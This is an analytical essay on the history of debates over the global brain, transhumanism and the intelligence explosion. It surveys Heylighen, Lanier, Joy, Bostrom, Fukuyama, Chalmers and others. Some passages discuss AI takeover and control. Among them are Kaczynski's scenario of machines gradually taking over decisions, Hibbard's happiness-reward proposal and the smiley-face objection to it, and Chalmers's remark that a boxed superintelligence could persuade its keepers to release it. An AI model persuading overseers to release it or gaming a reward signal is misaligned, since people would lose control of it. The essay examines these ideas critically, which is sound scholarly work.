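Heylighen reported in March 2000 that the most common objection to his view of society was that it disguised a totalitarian system. Words such as "control" and "collective" made some people think of Stalin. Others thought of the Borg, a race of cyborgs in *Star Trek* who share one mind and have no will of their own. He answered both charges in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The superorganism*.

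He argued that dictatorships arise because one person or group wants to keep its privileges, which the rulers of ancient empires did without any network. Soviet planners also lacked feedback, which he considered the most important part of a self-regulating system. They learned little about the results of their orders, so they could not work out how many left shoes the population needed. A global brain would keep adjusting to what people did. The example shows why Soviet planning was inefficient, but better feedback would have helped the secret police as much as it helped the factories.

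Heylighen answered the comparison with the Borg with the law of requisite variety, formulated by the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A system can stay in control only if it has at least as many different responses as there are kinds of disturbance. A house with a heater and no cooling can cope with frost but not with a heatwave. A society of identical minds would also have too few responses, so Heylighen concluded that the global organism "should maximize" the variety of its members' strategies and their capacity to decide for themselves. He thought people who disliked the comparison with insects were wrong to blame colony life for making insects dull, since a solitary cockroach is no freer or more creative than a termite.

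The American journalist James Surowiecki made a related case in *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004). He began with a livestock fair in 1906, where nearly 800 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average guess was within a pound of the correct weight. Surowiecki thought a crowd could be this accurate if its members had diverse opinions, formed them independently and drew on local knowledge, and if there was some way to combine their judgments.

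A small example shows why independence matters. A jar holds 1,000 beans, and three people guess 600, 900 and 1,500. Their average is exactly right. If the third person instead hears the other two guesses first and settles on 750, halfway between them, that person's guess improves from 500 too high to 250 too low, but the group's average drops from 1,000 to 750.

Heylighen and Surowiecki are right that diversity is useful to a group, but the group would not necessarily keep it. The third person had a good reason to listen to the others, as does everyone else. This is the free-rider problem again, and a planetary network would have no competitors to correct it. A group can also benefit from diversity while allowing its members only limited freedom. For example, an engineering firm benefits when its staff disagree about bridges, but it can still dismiss anyone who disagrees about who should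 own the firm.

Heylighen also compared the network's rules to a traffic code, which forbids driving on the wrong side of the road and so lets everyone drive further. On privacy, he promised that the record of a user's preferences would stay "strictly on the user's own computer". The large commercial services instead kept these records on their own machines.

Goertzel pressed Heylighen on freedom in an interview for H+ Magazine. Heylighen said that people would have as much freedom as they wanted, just as someone using a search engine can take the first result or keep scrolling. Goertzel replied that they had both grown up before the network mattered much, and that people shaped by it from childhood might not want freedom. He was unsure, though, because the Internet had also brought together eccentrics such as speakers of Lojban, a language modelled on formal logic. Heylighen conceded that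 a faster network would leave people less time to question its suggestions. He also called commercial secrecy a major obstacle, because nobody outside Google or Amazon could tell whether someone had paid to move an item up the list.

By the end of this exchange, Heylighen had shown that a Borg-like collective would be unintelligent, but not that a network run by a few companies would leave people free.

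### Lanier and the hive mind

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped create virtual reality, thought people's beliefs about the network were more dangerous than the network itself. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". Its followers hold that people are only patterns of information, that subjective experience is unimportant or unreal, and that computers will soon overwhelm everything else, perhaps around 2020.

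Lanier objected to Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by exchanging messages with both. If the judge fails, the computer may have become more intelligent, or the judge may have become less so. Lanier thought the second happened every day, as people made themselves stupid to make software look smart. He gave the example of Americans who borrowed money they did not need so that simple credit-rating programs would give them better scores.

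Kurzweil replied to Lanier in Edge's *One Half an Argument* and agreed that subjective experience is real and important, so the two disagreed less on this point than it seemed.

Six years later, Lanier (2006) wrote in *Digital Maoism* about Wikipedia and websites that ranked news by popularity. On 27 May 2006, when newspapers led with a serious earthquake in Java, he looked at a site that combined the selections of other sites, which were in turn based on their users' choices. It displayed a student's ice cream eating record at least as prominently as the earthquake. He called the hive mind "for the most part stupid and boring".

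Lanier did not think crowds were always stupid. He proposed that a crowd is more likely to be smart when:

- it does not define its own questions;
- a simple result, such as a single number, shows how good an answer is;
- individuals control the quality of the information it receives.

Guessing the number of beans in a jar meets the first two conditions, because someone else sets the question and anyone can check the answer by counting. Bollen and Heylighen's word-association experiments meet the first, because the researchers told the volunteers what to look for. A global brain that chose humanity's goals would fail the first condition and probably the second, because no number can settle whether a goal is worth having. Lanier also wanted to borrow slow procedures from older institutions. Elections and courts keep a country from rewriting its tax code every few minutes. He expected roughly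 that kind of constant change if a wiki wrote the laws.

Jimmy Wales replied that neither he nor any prominent Wikipedian he knew of had faith in collectives, and that individuals wrote the articles using their own judgement. Larry Sanger valued Wikipedia for organising an enormous amount of labour, not because averaging opinions produced truth. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired* and the best-known admirer of the hive mind, said the hive mind would always take us further than seemed possible but never all the way, so people add design and control from the top.

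These replies defend Wikipedia well by describing it as less of a hive than its admirers had claimed, but they give little support to the stronger claim that the network as a whole has a mind of its own. Lanier's point about lowered standards applies directly to that claim, because people who expect the Internet to think will tend to find thoughts in it.

### The largest nodes

Heylighen's assurances depend on people supplying most of the network's intelligence. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, doubted that this would last. He argued on a slide headed *Large Machines in the Global Brain* that the largest nodes of a growing global brain must eventually be machines, and that their size would give them a strong influence on its values. He thought people were right to fear this, because they had fought so long for a broad say in what their societies value.

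The argument that humans will become obsolete is hard to answer. A company can double the size of its computer by buying another one, but nobody can double the size of a person's brain. A person might contribute a few opinions a day, while one ranking program decides which opinions a hundred million people see. Ashby's law requires variety in the system's responses, but machines could come to supply that variety too, so the law does not ensure that people remain necessary.

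In 2001 Hibbard proposed to deal with this problem by building machines whose goal is human happiness. They would learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and posture, and treat it as a reward. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful enough machine might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. This is an objection to Hibbard's method, not to his diagnosis. If the machines' values matter this much, then the freedom of people in the network depends on who sets those values and whether the method works, and Heylighen's account of self-organisation settles neither question.

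### Joy's proposal to stop

Bill Joy became alarmed in the autumn of 1998, when he heard Kurzweil tell the philosopher John Searle in a hotel bar that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Searle said this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction and was surprised to hear it from Kurzweil, whom he respected. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) describes what he read next.

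Kurzweil had given Bill Joy part of a forthcoming book, which quoted a passage about two possible futures. In one, machines make decisions that bring better results than human ones, so people rely on them more and more, until switching them off would amount to suicide. This happens without people handing over power or machines seizing it. In the other, a tiny elite controls the machines and no longer needs everyone else's work. It may kill the rest, let them die out or keep them as contented pets. The book reveals on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in the argument. The first scenario is an early account of what later writers call gradual disempowerment.

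Joy himself argued that an engineered germ, a microscopic machine or a robot might make copies of itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. If the number of copies doubled every hour, one could become a billion in thirty hours. Nuclear weapons had also needed rare materials and large, visible facilities. He expected the new technologies to need only knowledge, which would let small groups or individuals cause mass destruction.

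The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy rejected this defence because he feared that it might attack the living world, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He also rejected escape into space, which would leave most people behind. He concluded that the remaining option was relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies or pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

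Joy cited biological weapons as a precedent. The United States gave them up unilaterally, and a treaty banning them followed in 1972. He admitted that compliance would be harder to check for technologies with a large commercial market, and that inspections would conflict with privacy and trade secrets. He wanted scientists to swear an oath like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a worse precedent than Joy suggested. It had no system of inspection, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, which defectors had exposed years before Joy wrote. The precedent shows that a government can give up a weapon it thinks it can do without, but also that a rival may take advantage.

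Kurzweil (2000) replied that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. But he partly agreed with Joy. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he accepted a narrow form of relinquishment, such as giving up machines that can copy themselves in the open environment. The same year, he and Joy wrote an article in *The New York Times* condemning the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they regarded as the design of a weapon.

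Joy's argument about self-replication is much stronger for germs than for machines. An influenza virus needs only a host to copy itself, but a robot needs chips, motors and electricity. A robot population would therefore depend on the kind of large facilities that Joy said the new dangers could do without. This does not make robots safe, but Joy's case about machines relied mostly on Moravec's forecast that superior robots would displace humans.

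Lanier thought Joy was worrying about the wrong thing. Computers were getting faster much more quickly than software was getting better. His old laptop had taken an hour to index its files, and his new, far faster one took a whole night. If this went on, he joked, maintaining software would employ nearly everyone alive on "a planet of helpdesks", and a Windows crash would save us from the robots. This argument has since proved weak. Lanier assumed that someone would have to write the software for an intelligent machine, but researchers found that they could train programs on large amounts of data instead. AI systems now write and repair large programs.

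His other point has held up better. He wrote that whatever happened would be the responsibility of particular people who did particular things, and that treating technology as though it ran by itself avoided that responsibility. This criticism applies to Kurzweil's use of the word "inevitable", but less to Joy, who was asking particular people to stop.

### War over the machines

Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains in Japan and later in China, expected people to fight each other before any machine attacked them. In 1989 he predicted brain-like computers with millions or billions of artificial neurons within one to two generations, in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, an essay published the following year (de Garis, 1990). His "artilects", short for artificial intellects, would eventually be trillions of trillions of times more capable than people.

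De Garis, in *The Artilect War*, divides humanity over whether to build them. The Cosmists want to, and regard it as something close to creating gods. The Terrans are opposed. A third camp hopes to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* gives the reasoning that leads from this disagreement to war:

1. An artilect might one day decide that humans are pests, and it could exterminate them easily.
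2. Building one therefore puts the whole species at risk.
3. If the Cosmists insist on building artilects, the Terrans will in the end try to exterminate the Cosmists.
4. The Cosmists will see this coming and arm themselves.

About 200 million people died for political reasons in the twentieth century. De Garis assumed that a war over the survival of the species, fought with twenty-first-century weapons, would kill billions.

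He was early to see that building such machines could become a major political issue, but his argument that this would lead to war is weak. People who think a project might kill everyone can vote, sue, strike or bargain, and the Terrans would probably include most of the world's voters. More powerful weapons would not necessarily cause the death toll he predicts, either. Bombs became about a thousand times more powerful in the decade after 1945, yet wars killed far fewer people in the second half of the century than in the first. The argument is useful as a warning about one situation, in which a government believes that a rival is about to build something unstoppable and that only an attack can prevent it.

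### Competition without enjoyment

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) questioned the comforting belief that evolution, if left alone, keeps producing more valuable forms of life. It described two futures in which everything worth caring about disappears without war or malice, even as complexity and intelligence keep increasing.

The first begins with uploads, who can copy themselves and rearrange their own minds. An upload may find it cheaper to rent modules for arithmetic, language, planning and much else than to keep those abilities itself. Minds that contract out more of their work outcompete minds that do everything themselves, until the economy consists of highly capable parts that trade services with each other. If neither the parts nor their combinations are conscious, this advanced society contains no conscious beings.

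In the second future, the minds remain conscious but never enjoy themselves. Bostrom suggested that people came to love music, jokes, dancing and art partly because these were useful to our ancestors, for instance as hard-to-fake displays of health and talent. Minds that can inspect each other directly don't need such displays. If endless repetitive work earns the most, minds that do nothing else will multiply fastest.

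Minds that only work need just a small growth advantage to outnumber those that also enjoy themselves. Suppose one mind in a hundred does nothing but work, and that such minds double in number every year. The others spend a tenth of their resources on enjoyment, so their numbers grow by only 90 percent a year. The workers make up half the population after about 90 years and 99 percent after about 180. At first nobody is worse off, because the others are still multiplying. The others become worse off when energy and raw materials run short and the workers can outbid them.

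The mechanism works only if minds can copy themselves with few resources and pass on their habits. Enjoyment must also make minds less competitive, although for humans rest and play often improve the work. The first future also requires that a system can be fully competent without being conscious, and nobody knows whether that is possible. Bostrom reasonably presented both futures as possibilities, without claiming they were likely. That is enough to defeat the idea that whatever wins the competition must be our worthy successor.

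Bostrom proposed changing what evolution favours. In the example, a tax of 10 percent on the workers' yearly gains would cancel their advantage, and giving the proceeds to the others would reverse it. But a country that did this alone would fall behind its untaxed neighbours. He therefore argued that under some conditions only a "singleton" could solve the problem, meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. The singleton would have to exist before the pure workers had spread too far for anyone to tax them.

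A singleton brings back the problem of freedom because, unlike John Stewart's warlord, it has no rivals. The competition that Bostrom wanted to suppress also restrains rulers, and neither he nor the global brain theorists found a way to keep that restraint without the competition.

### Human nature and equal dignity

Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, feared that engineering humans would undermine the idea of equality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argued that people who differ in strength, beauty and intelligence can still claim equal rights because they share some essential human quality. He called this quality "Factor X" and described it as the combination of reason, language, emotion and consciousness that human genes produce. He asked what rights people would claim if they engineered themselves to be different from the rest, and what rights they would leave to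 everyone else. In 2004, when *Foreign Policy* magazine asked several writers to name the world's most dangerous idea, he chose transhumanism.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a more precise argument in *The Future of Human Nature*, which appeared in German in 2001. A daughter who resents the piano lessons her parents chose can argue with them and stop practising, but she cannot undo their choice of genes to make her musical. Habermas thought such genetic choices would make it harder for her to see herself as the author of her own life and would create a permanent inequality between her and the people who designed her. He accepted genetic treatment of serious diseases because the child would presumably agree to it.

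Nobody chooses their own genes now, so the daughter loses no control she would otherwise have had. Habermas knew this, but he objected that another person's intention replaces chance. That could well change how she feels about her parents, but it seems less important than whether the choice leaves her with more options or fewer. A child given an ear for music, for example, can still become a plumber. The argument also applies only to changes made to children, so an adult who wants to alter their own brain can accept all of it.

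Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) answered Fukuyama, the bioethicist Leon Kass and others he called bioconservatives. He separated the fear that being posthuman would in itself be degrading from the fear that posthumans would threaten ordinary people.

In reply to the first objection, Bostrom pointed out that cancer, malaria and dementia are natural too, so being natural does not make something good. He wrote that dignity lies in what we are and can become, "not in our pedigree or our causal origin". First Things' *Transhumanists and "Human Dignity"* quotes this passage in order to criticise it. Bostrom argued that technology has already shaped much of what we are. A hunter-gatherer might think a modern city-dweller posthuman, yet city-dwellers don't think they have lost their dignity. He called it a double standard to accept past changes and condemn future ones.

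George Annas, an American health lawyer, shared the second fear. He wanted a treaty to make inheritable changes to the human species a crime against humanity because he thought they could lead to genocide. Bostrom answered that modern societies already include people of very unequal abilities and protect them with the same laws, so a wider range of abilities need not destroy such a society.

Bostrom has the stronger argument about the first fear. Fukuyama's Factor X is so vague that it is hard to say who has it. A person with a severe brain injury may lack several of the listed abilities and still has full human rights, so rights do not seem to depend on having the complete set. Neither side won the argument about the second fear. Bostrom shows how humans and posthumans ought to treat each other, but not how they would. The gap between them would be far larger than any between beings that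 have equal rights today, and humans have not treated chimpanzees well.

Bostrom complicated his own position three years later in *Dignity and Enhancement* (2008), which examined dignity as a kind of excellence that comes in degrees and that things other than humans can have. On this view, enhancement might increase a person's dignity, but one being could also have more dignity than another, which was close to what Fukuyama feared. Bostrom could reply that excellence and equal moral standing are different things, both called dignity. In The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom*, the political scientist Charles Rubin objected that Bostrom had taken the idea from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai but left out that Kolnai had wondered whether dignity needs a moral order that humans did not make.

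Humanity+ is blunter in its questions and answers, accepting the charge of tampering with nature and saying this is nothing to be ashamed of, because people have done it since the invention of the wheel. On inequality, it argues that new technologies usually start out expensive and become cheaper, and that society can subsidise the ones that matter. This has been true of telephones and vaccines, but it is less reassuring if the first people to enhance themselves gain enough of a lead to decide what everyone else may have.

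### Minds, bodies and Searle's wager

N. Katherine Hayles, an American literary scholar, found Moravec's account of uploading nightmarish. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), she asked how people came to think that a mind could leave its body behind. She traced the idea to the American scientists who created cybernetics and information theory in the 1940s. Claude Shannon had defined the information in a message by its probability alone. The result of a fair coin toss therefore carries one bit, whether it is sent by telegraph or postcard and whatever it means to the recipient. This was a sensible choice for designing telephone lines, but Hayles argued that others forgot it was a choice and began to treat information as more real than the matter that carries it.

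Hayles's history is persuasive, and Moravec's "pattern identity" is a fair example of what she describes, but it is only a partial objection to uploading. Moravec agrees that a pattern always needs some material, and he gives his uploads computers to run on and robot bodies to move. He denies that the material has to be flesh. Hayles can answer that human thought depends on hormones, posture, hunger and a lifetime of movement, so a copy of the brain alone would leave out much of the person. But this is a claim about how much has to be copied, and a determined uploader would copy the missing parts too.

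Hayles hoped for a posthuman that welcomes information technology without fantasies of unlimited power or "disembodied immortality". She did not want to return to an older picture of the human being. Her view places her among Ferrando's critical posthumanists.

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar had defended some kinds of enhancement in an earlier book. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he opposed only radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond present human limits. He argued that the value of many experiences depends on the species of the one who has them. Loving a particular child or finishing a marathon matters to humans, but might mean nothing to a being who has existed for a thousand years and runs a marathon in a minute. Someone who became such a being might lose most of what they now value, even if they gained a great deal by the new being's standards.

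Agar also treated the dispute about machine consciousness as a bet, modelled on Pascal's wager about God. If Kurzweil is right, a person who uploads remains conscious and enjoys a longer and richer life, but if Searle is right, that person dies and is replaced by an unconscious program. Agar concluded that refusing is the rational choice, because someone who refuses stays alive in either case, and medicine should offer a long and healthy biological life by the time uploading is possible.

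Which choice is the better bet depends on the stakes. Suppose refusing gives a person 150 good years and a successful upload gives 10,000. If both kinds of year are equally good, uploading has the higher expected number of years whenever its chance of working exceeds 1.5 percent. Agar therefore needs his first argument to support the second, because refusing is clearly the better choice only if a posthuman's years are worth little to the person choosing now. The wager gives someone who is dying anyway no reason to refuse.

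### Religion in secular form

Several critics said the whole outlook was religious. Lanier called the belief in a coming takeover by computers an eschatology, a doctrine of the last things, and compared its sense of destiny to that of Marxism. The outlook does have parallels with religion, since uploading is meant to provide life after death, the Singularity resembles a day of judgement, and a superintelligence would know nearly everything. Some supporters accepted part of the comparison. Heylighen wrote that a believer might see the shared consciousness of the global brain as union with God, and that the idea offers a similar sense of belonging to something larger.

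In *Virtual Immortality*, first published in German in 2004, the scholar of religion Oliver Krüger traced the hope of uploading and of an intelligent universe back through Teilhard and the Enlightenment's faith in progress to Christian ideas about the end of the world. He was more careful than many who compare transhumanism to religion, and did not classify it as one. He also noted that people can indefinitely keep selling books and lectures about a future that is always about to arrive.

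Transhumanists did not deny their movement's religious ancestry. Bostrom (2005) begins *A History of Transhumanist Thought* by remarking that the desire for new capacities is as old as the human species, then discusses ceremonial burial and early religious writings. According to the Humanity+ text, transhumanism can give people direction and purpose as a religion does, but transhumanists rely on science and technology rather than supernatural help.

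That difference matters for whether the hopes are true. People told stories about flying, such as the story of Icarus, long before they built aircraft, and those stories were not evidence that aircraft were impossible. Whether a program can match a brain depends on how brains and programs work, and Moravec's hopes have no bearing on whether his estimate from the retina is right. Most of the forecasts also come with dates, so people can check them when those dates arrive.

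The comparison gives a reason for suspicion, because people who badly want to escape death may judge the evidence for an escape too generously. In 1993, Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that several colleagues who expected uploading had dated it to about the time they would turn seventy. Kelly later turned this into a tongue-in-cheek law. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared published predictions of human-level AI with the predictors' ages and found no such pattern. However, many of the predictions put its arrival 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when people made them.

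## One superintelligent machine or an intelligent network? The dispute of 2010 to 2017

Until 2010, people argued about the intelligence explosion mostly in popular books, on mailing lists and at conferences outside universities. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, wanted academics to take it seriously. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) set out the argument in numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Two years later, Heylighen agreed that superhuman intelligence was coming but argued that it would belong to the whole network of people and machines.

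### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. AI++ is his term for superintelligence. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
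4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of energy or a decision to stop.

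Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Bostrom and Carl Shulman pointed out a weakness in the second argument. Evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, and only planets where that luck occurred would have intelligent beings to consider the question. Chalmers later gave the second argument a secondary role.

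The second premise depends on how people build the first AI, because some methods cannot easily be improved to produce greater intelligence. Humans usually create intelligence through biological reproduction, and Chalmers remarks that getting better at it does not produce more intelligent babies. Simulating a brain has the same limitation, since a more accurate simulation only matches the original brain more closely. Machine learning does not, because its users can improve the learning method or train the program for longer.

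The third premise repeats Good's reasoning and supplies the missing step. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its makers by some amount, and each system can build a successor that is better by at least the same amount, the result after enough steps is AI++. This requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one designer is 10 percent more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design must be at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best machine the other can design.

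His evidence for the thesis is thin. He says that Turing's ability as a designer was only somewhat greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and designed no computers, so intelligence may not explain Turing's achievement.

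Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion requires only that some ability, such as programming, helps a system make successors with more of that ability, and that other abilities people care about rise with it. It does not require a single scale of intelligence. He thought such a rise more plausible for science than for happiness. He thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument, but he expected that if anything prevented an explosion, it would be people or machines choosing not to continue.

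The claim that superintelligence will be a single machine is not part of the argument. Chalmers counted people with brain implants, and even "technologically extended minds", as artificial, so a person who thought well enough with the help of a network could be an AI+. But he expected such combinations to be at best a first stage, because neurons are slow and a system that kept them would fall behind one that did not. He described four places people might have in a world of AI++ (extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration) and preferred integration, which he thought would probably mean giving up the biological brain altogether.

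### The brain in a vat

Chalmers suggested developing AI inside a simulated world as a safety measure, so that people could study it before giving it access to ours. He admitted that a "leakproof" world was impossible, since watching the AI already lets information out, and a superintelligence that could communicate with its keepers would persuade them to release it. In his reply in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, Heylighen doubted that there would be a superintelligence to release.

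Heylighen argued that intelligence develops through constant, detailed interaction between a body and its surroundings. Someone learning to carry a full cup across a room spills some, slows down and tries again, and so improves without being given rules. A program confined to a computer gets no such feedback. Its knowledge comes from people, who gained it over millions of lives spent doing things, and it cannot check for itself whether that knowledge is right or replace it when the world changes. He concluded that superhuman intelligence could arise only in a system that already has many bodies and senses and a great deal of knowledge, and that the network of people and their technology is the only such system.

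The journal printed 26 responses to Chalmers. In a second article with the same main title, Chalmers counted about four of them as wholeheartedly in favour of a singularity and about seven as wholehearted sceptics. He put Heylighen among the sceptics, which is only partly right, because Heylighen expected superhuman intelligence but disagreed about where it would emerge.

Chalmers answered that if intelligence needs a body and a culture, engineers can supply them. They can put the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. This is a good answer to the claim that an artificial system *cannot* have what it needs, but Heylighen still has a point about time. If a research project takes nine months of thinking and one month of waiting on experiments, a machine that thinks a million times faster still has to wait the month, so it finishes only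 about ten times sooner. Waiting for feedback from the world slows an intelligence explosion considerably, although a tenfold gain in every science would still be enormous.

The objection about borrowed knowledge is also weaker than it appears, because every scientist starts with borrowed knowledge and some go beyond it. In October 2017 the company DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to nil. AlphaGo Zero was in a sense a brain in a vat, and it still became better at Go than anyone outside. But the rules of Go determine exactly who has won, so the program could get all the feedback it needed from its own games. Heylighen's argument holds up better for medicine or politics, where nobody can write down the rules and a program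 has to find out what works by trying things in the world.

### Does improvement level off?

Heylighen's other objection was that a process applied repeatedly to its own output usually settles into a stable state. Taking the square root of 100 again and again, for example, gives 10, 3.16, 1.78, 1.33 and so on, approaching 1. He expected the same of a machine that improves itself without outside help, with less left to improve in each round.

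The square root does behave this way, but other operations do not. Repeatedly squaring 1.1 gives 1.21, 1.46, 2.14, 4.59 and 21.1, and the results keep growing without limit. Repeatedly squaring 0.9 gives results that approach zero. Repetition alone therefore does not determine whether a process levels off.

The table compares three machines that start with an ability of 100. The first gains 50 percent in every round. The second gains 50 percent, then 25, then 12.5, halving each time. The third also gains 50 percent in the first round, but its gains shrink more slowly, to a half of that first gain, then a third of it, then a quarter, and so on.

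| Rounds | Steady gains | Halving gains | Slowly shrinking gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 225 | 188 | 188 |
| 3 | 338 | 211 | 219 |
| 5 | 759 | 231 | 271 |
| 10 | 5,767 | 238 | 370 |
| 20 | 332,526 | 238 | 514 |

The machine with steady gains improves explosively, while the one with halving gains never quite reaches 239. The third can improve without limit, but it takes 78 rounds to become ten times as capable as it was at the start and nearly 8,000 to become a hundred times as capable. The second and third machines are indistinguishable after two rounds, so we can't predict much about the long run from a few early improvements.

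Heylighen's example illustrates his claim but doesn't prove it, because he chose an operation with falling returns, and the dispute is over whether AI research has falling returns. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had similarly objected in the same journal that ever smaller increments reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his premise ruled this out, since it makes each increment at least as large as the first. The reply is logically correct, but it leaves open whether the premise is true. Chalmers acknowledged that his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

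Thorstad supplies some of the missing evidence. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of research on computer chips fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level. He also cites a model from 1960 that fitted past population growth well and predicted an infinite human population in 2026, though growth slowed long before then.

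These figures make the proportionality thesis doubtful as a general rule, but they do not refute Chalmers. Although productivity fell, chips kept improving exponentially because companies spent far more and hired far more people. An AI that can do research might add to that workforce much faster than any company can hire.

Bostrom expressed the same contest as a fraction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The rate of improvement equals the design effort put into a system divided by how hard it is to improve. If a machine twice as intelligent contributes twice the effort, and the next improvement is no harder than the last, growth is exponential. If the next improvement is also twice as hard, intelligence rises at a constant speed and there is no explosion. If the difficulty grows faster than the effort, progress slows.

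Any such calculation depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Thorstad reports that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But on the usual chess scale, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so linear gains in rating mean exponential gains in odds. Chalmers had already conceded that rescaling intelligence could make his argument fail. It is therefore safer to ask what a system can do after each round of improvement than how many units of intelligence it has gained.

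### Heylighen's return to Eden

Heylighen had argued that a lone machine would level off, so he had to explain why the network would not. He founded the Global Brain Institute in Brussels in 2012 partly to answer this question. PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* describes its subject as self-organisation and the forms of distributed intelligence that emerge from the Internet.

The institute worked on a computer simulation, which Heylighen outlines briefly in *The Global Brain*. The simulation represents people and devices as agents joined by links of different strengths. "Challenges", meaning problems, questions or opportunities, travel along the links, and each agent deals with what it can. When an agent benefits from a challenge, the link it arrived through gets stronger. For example, a farmer with a broken pump might ask a neighbour, who passes the question to a mechanic. If the mechanic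 earns money from the repair, similar questions will reach her more directly next time.

This corrects a fault in the rules that Bollen and Heylighen tested in the 1990s, which strengthened a link whenever someone used it, useful or not. But an agent's benefit is still a poor guide to truth. A rumour that entertains readers and earns money for its publisher benefits everyone who passes it on, even if it is false.

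Heylighen described where he thought the process would lead in *Return to Eden?*, an essay that he circulated in 2013 and that Goertzel and his father then included in a book. According to the abstract, which appears in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, the singularity will be spread across all people and artefacts that the Internet connects. Within a few decades, the network will have practical versions of four attributes that believers give to God:

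- **Omniscience:** it knows everything needed to solve our problems.
- **Omnipresence:** it is available anywhere at any time.
- **Omnipotence:** it can provide any product or service at negligible cost.
- **Omnibenevolence:** it aims at the greatest happiness of the greatest number.

Omnipresence is the easiest to imagine, since satellites and phones already come close. Omnipotence would not extend to things that are valuable because they are scarce. A network might build everyone a house for next to nothing, but there would still be too little beachfront land for everyone who wanted it.

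The abstract bases the four attributes on present trends, technologies and evolutionary mechanisms, which support benevolence the least. A network that strengthens links when its members benefit will tend to serve them, but the total benefit can rise while some people lose. If ten people each gain one unit and an eleventh loses five, the total still rises by five units, and nothing in the mechanism protects the eleventh person. In Heylighen's utopia, the network also challenges people to develop their abilities, which many of them may enjoy less than being left alone.

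In the essay, Heylighen admits four dangers on the way. Failures may cascade through a closely connected system, for example when a power cut disables the phones that engineers need to restore the power. "Psychological parasites" may make people lose touch with reality. People may lose abilities through a passive and unnatural way of life. Changes that come too fast may provoke a conservative backlash. Heylighen proposes precautions, including a "global immune system".

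The loss of abilities damages his own case the most. He had argued against Chalmers that the network needs people because they bring it knowledge from the world. If the network does so much for them that they stop acquiring this knowledge, it will either become less intelligent or come to rely instead on machines with their own sensors. An immune system would need someone to decide which ideas are parasites, and the ideas of the people behind a conservative backlash might well be among them.

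Heylighen calls the scenario "fundamentally optimistic" and a necessary counterweight to predictions of doom, including those about superintelligent robots. The most influential of those predictions appeared the year after he circulated his essay.

### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom's book divides superintelligence into three forms, which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* summarise. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, even if it works no faster than they do. The speed and quality forms roughly correspond to what Humanity+ calls weak and strong superintelligence. Heylighen's network fits the collective form.

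Bostrom sets a very high standard for collective superintelligence. He imagines "MegaEarth", a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If a scientist of Einstein's calibre turns up once in every ten billion people, 700,000 of them are alive there at once. Bostrom is willing to call that civilisation a collective superintelligence. Our own population cannot grow a millionfold, so a comparable gain would require either vastly better organisation or machines that do most of the additional thinking.

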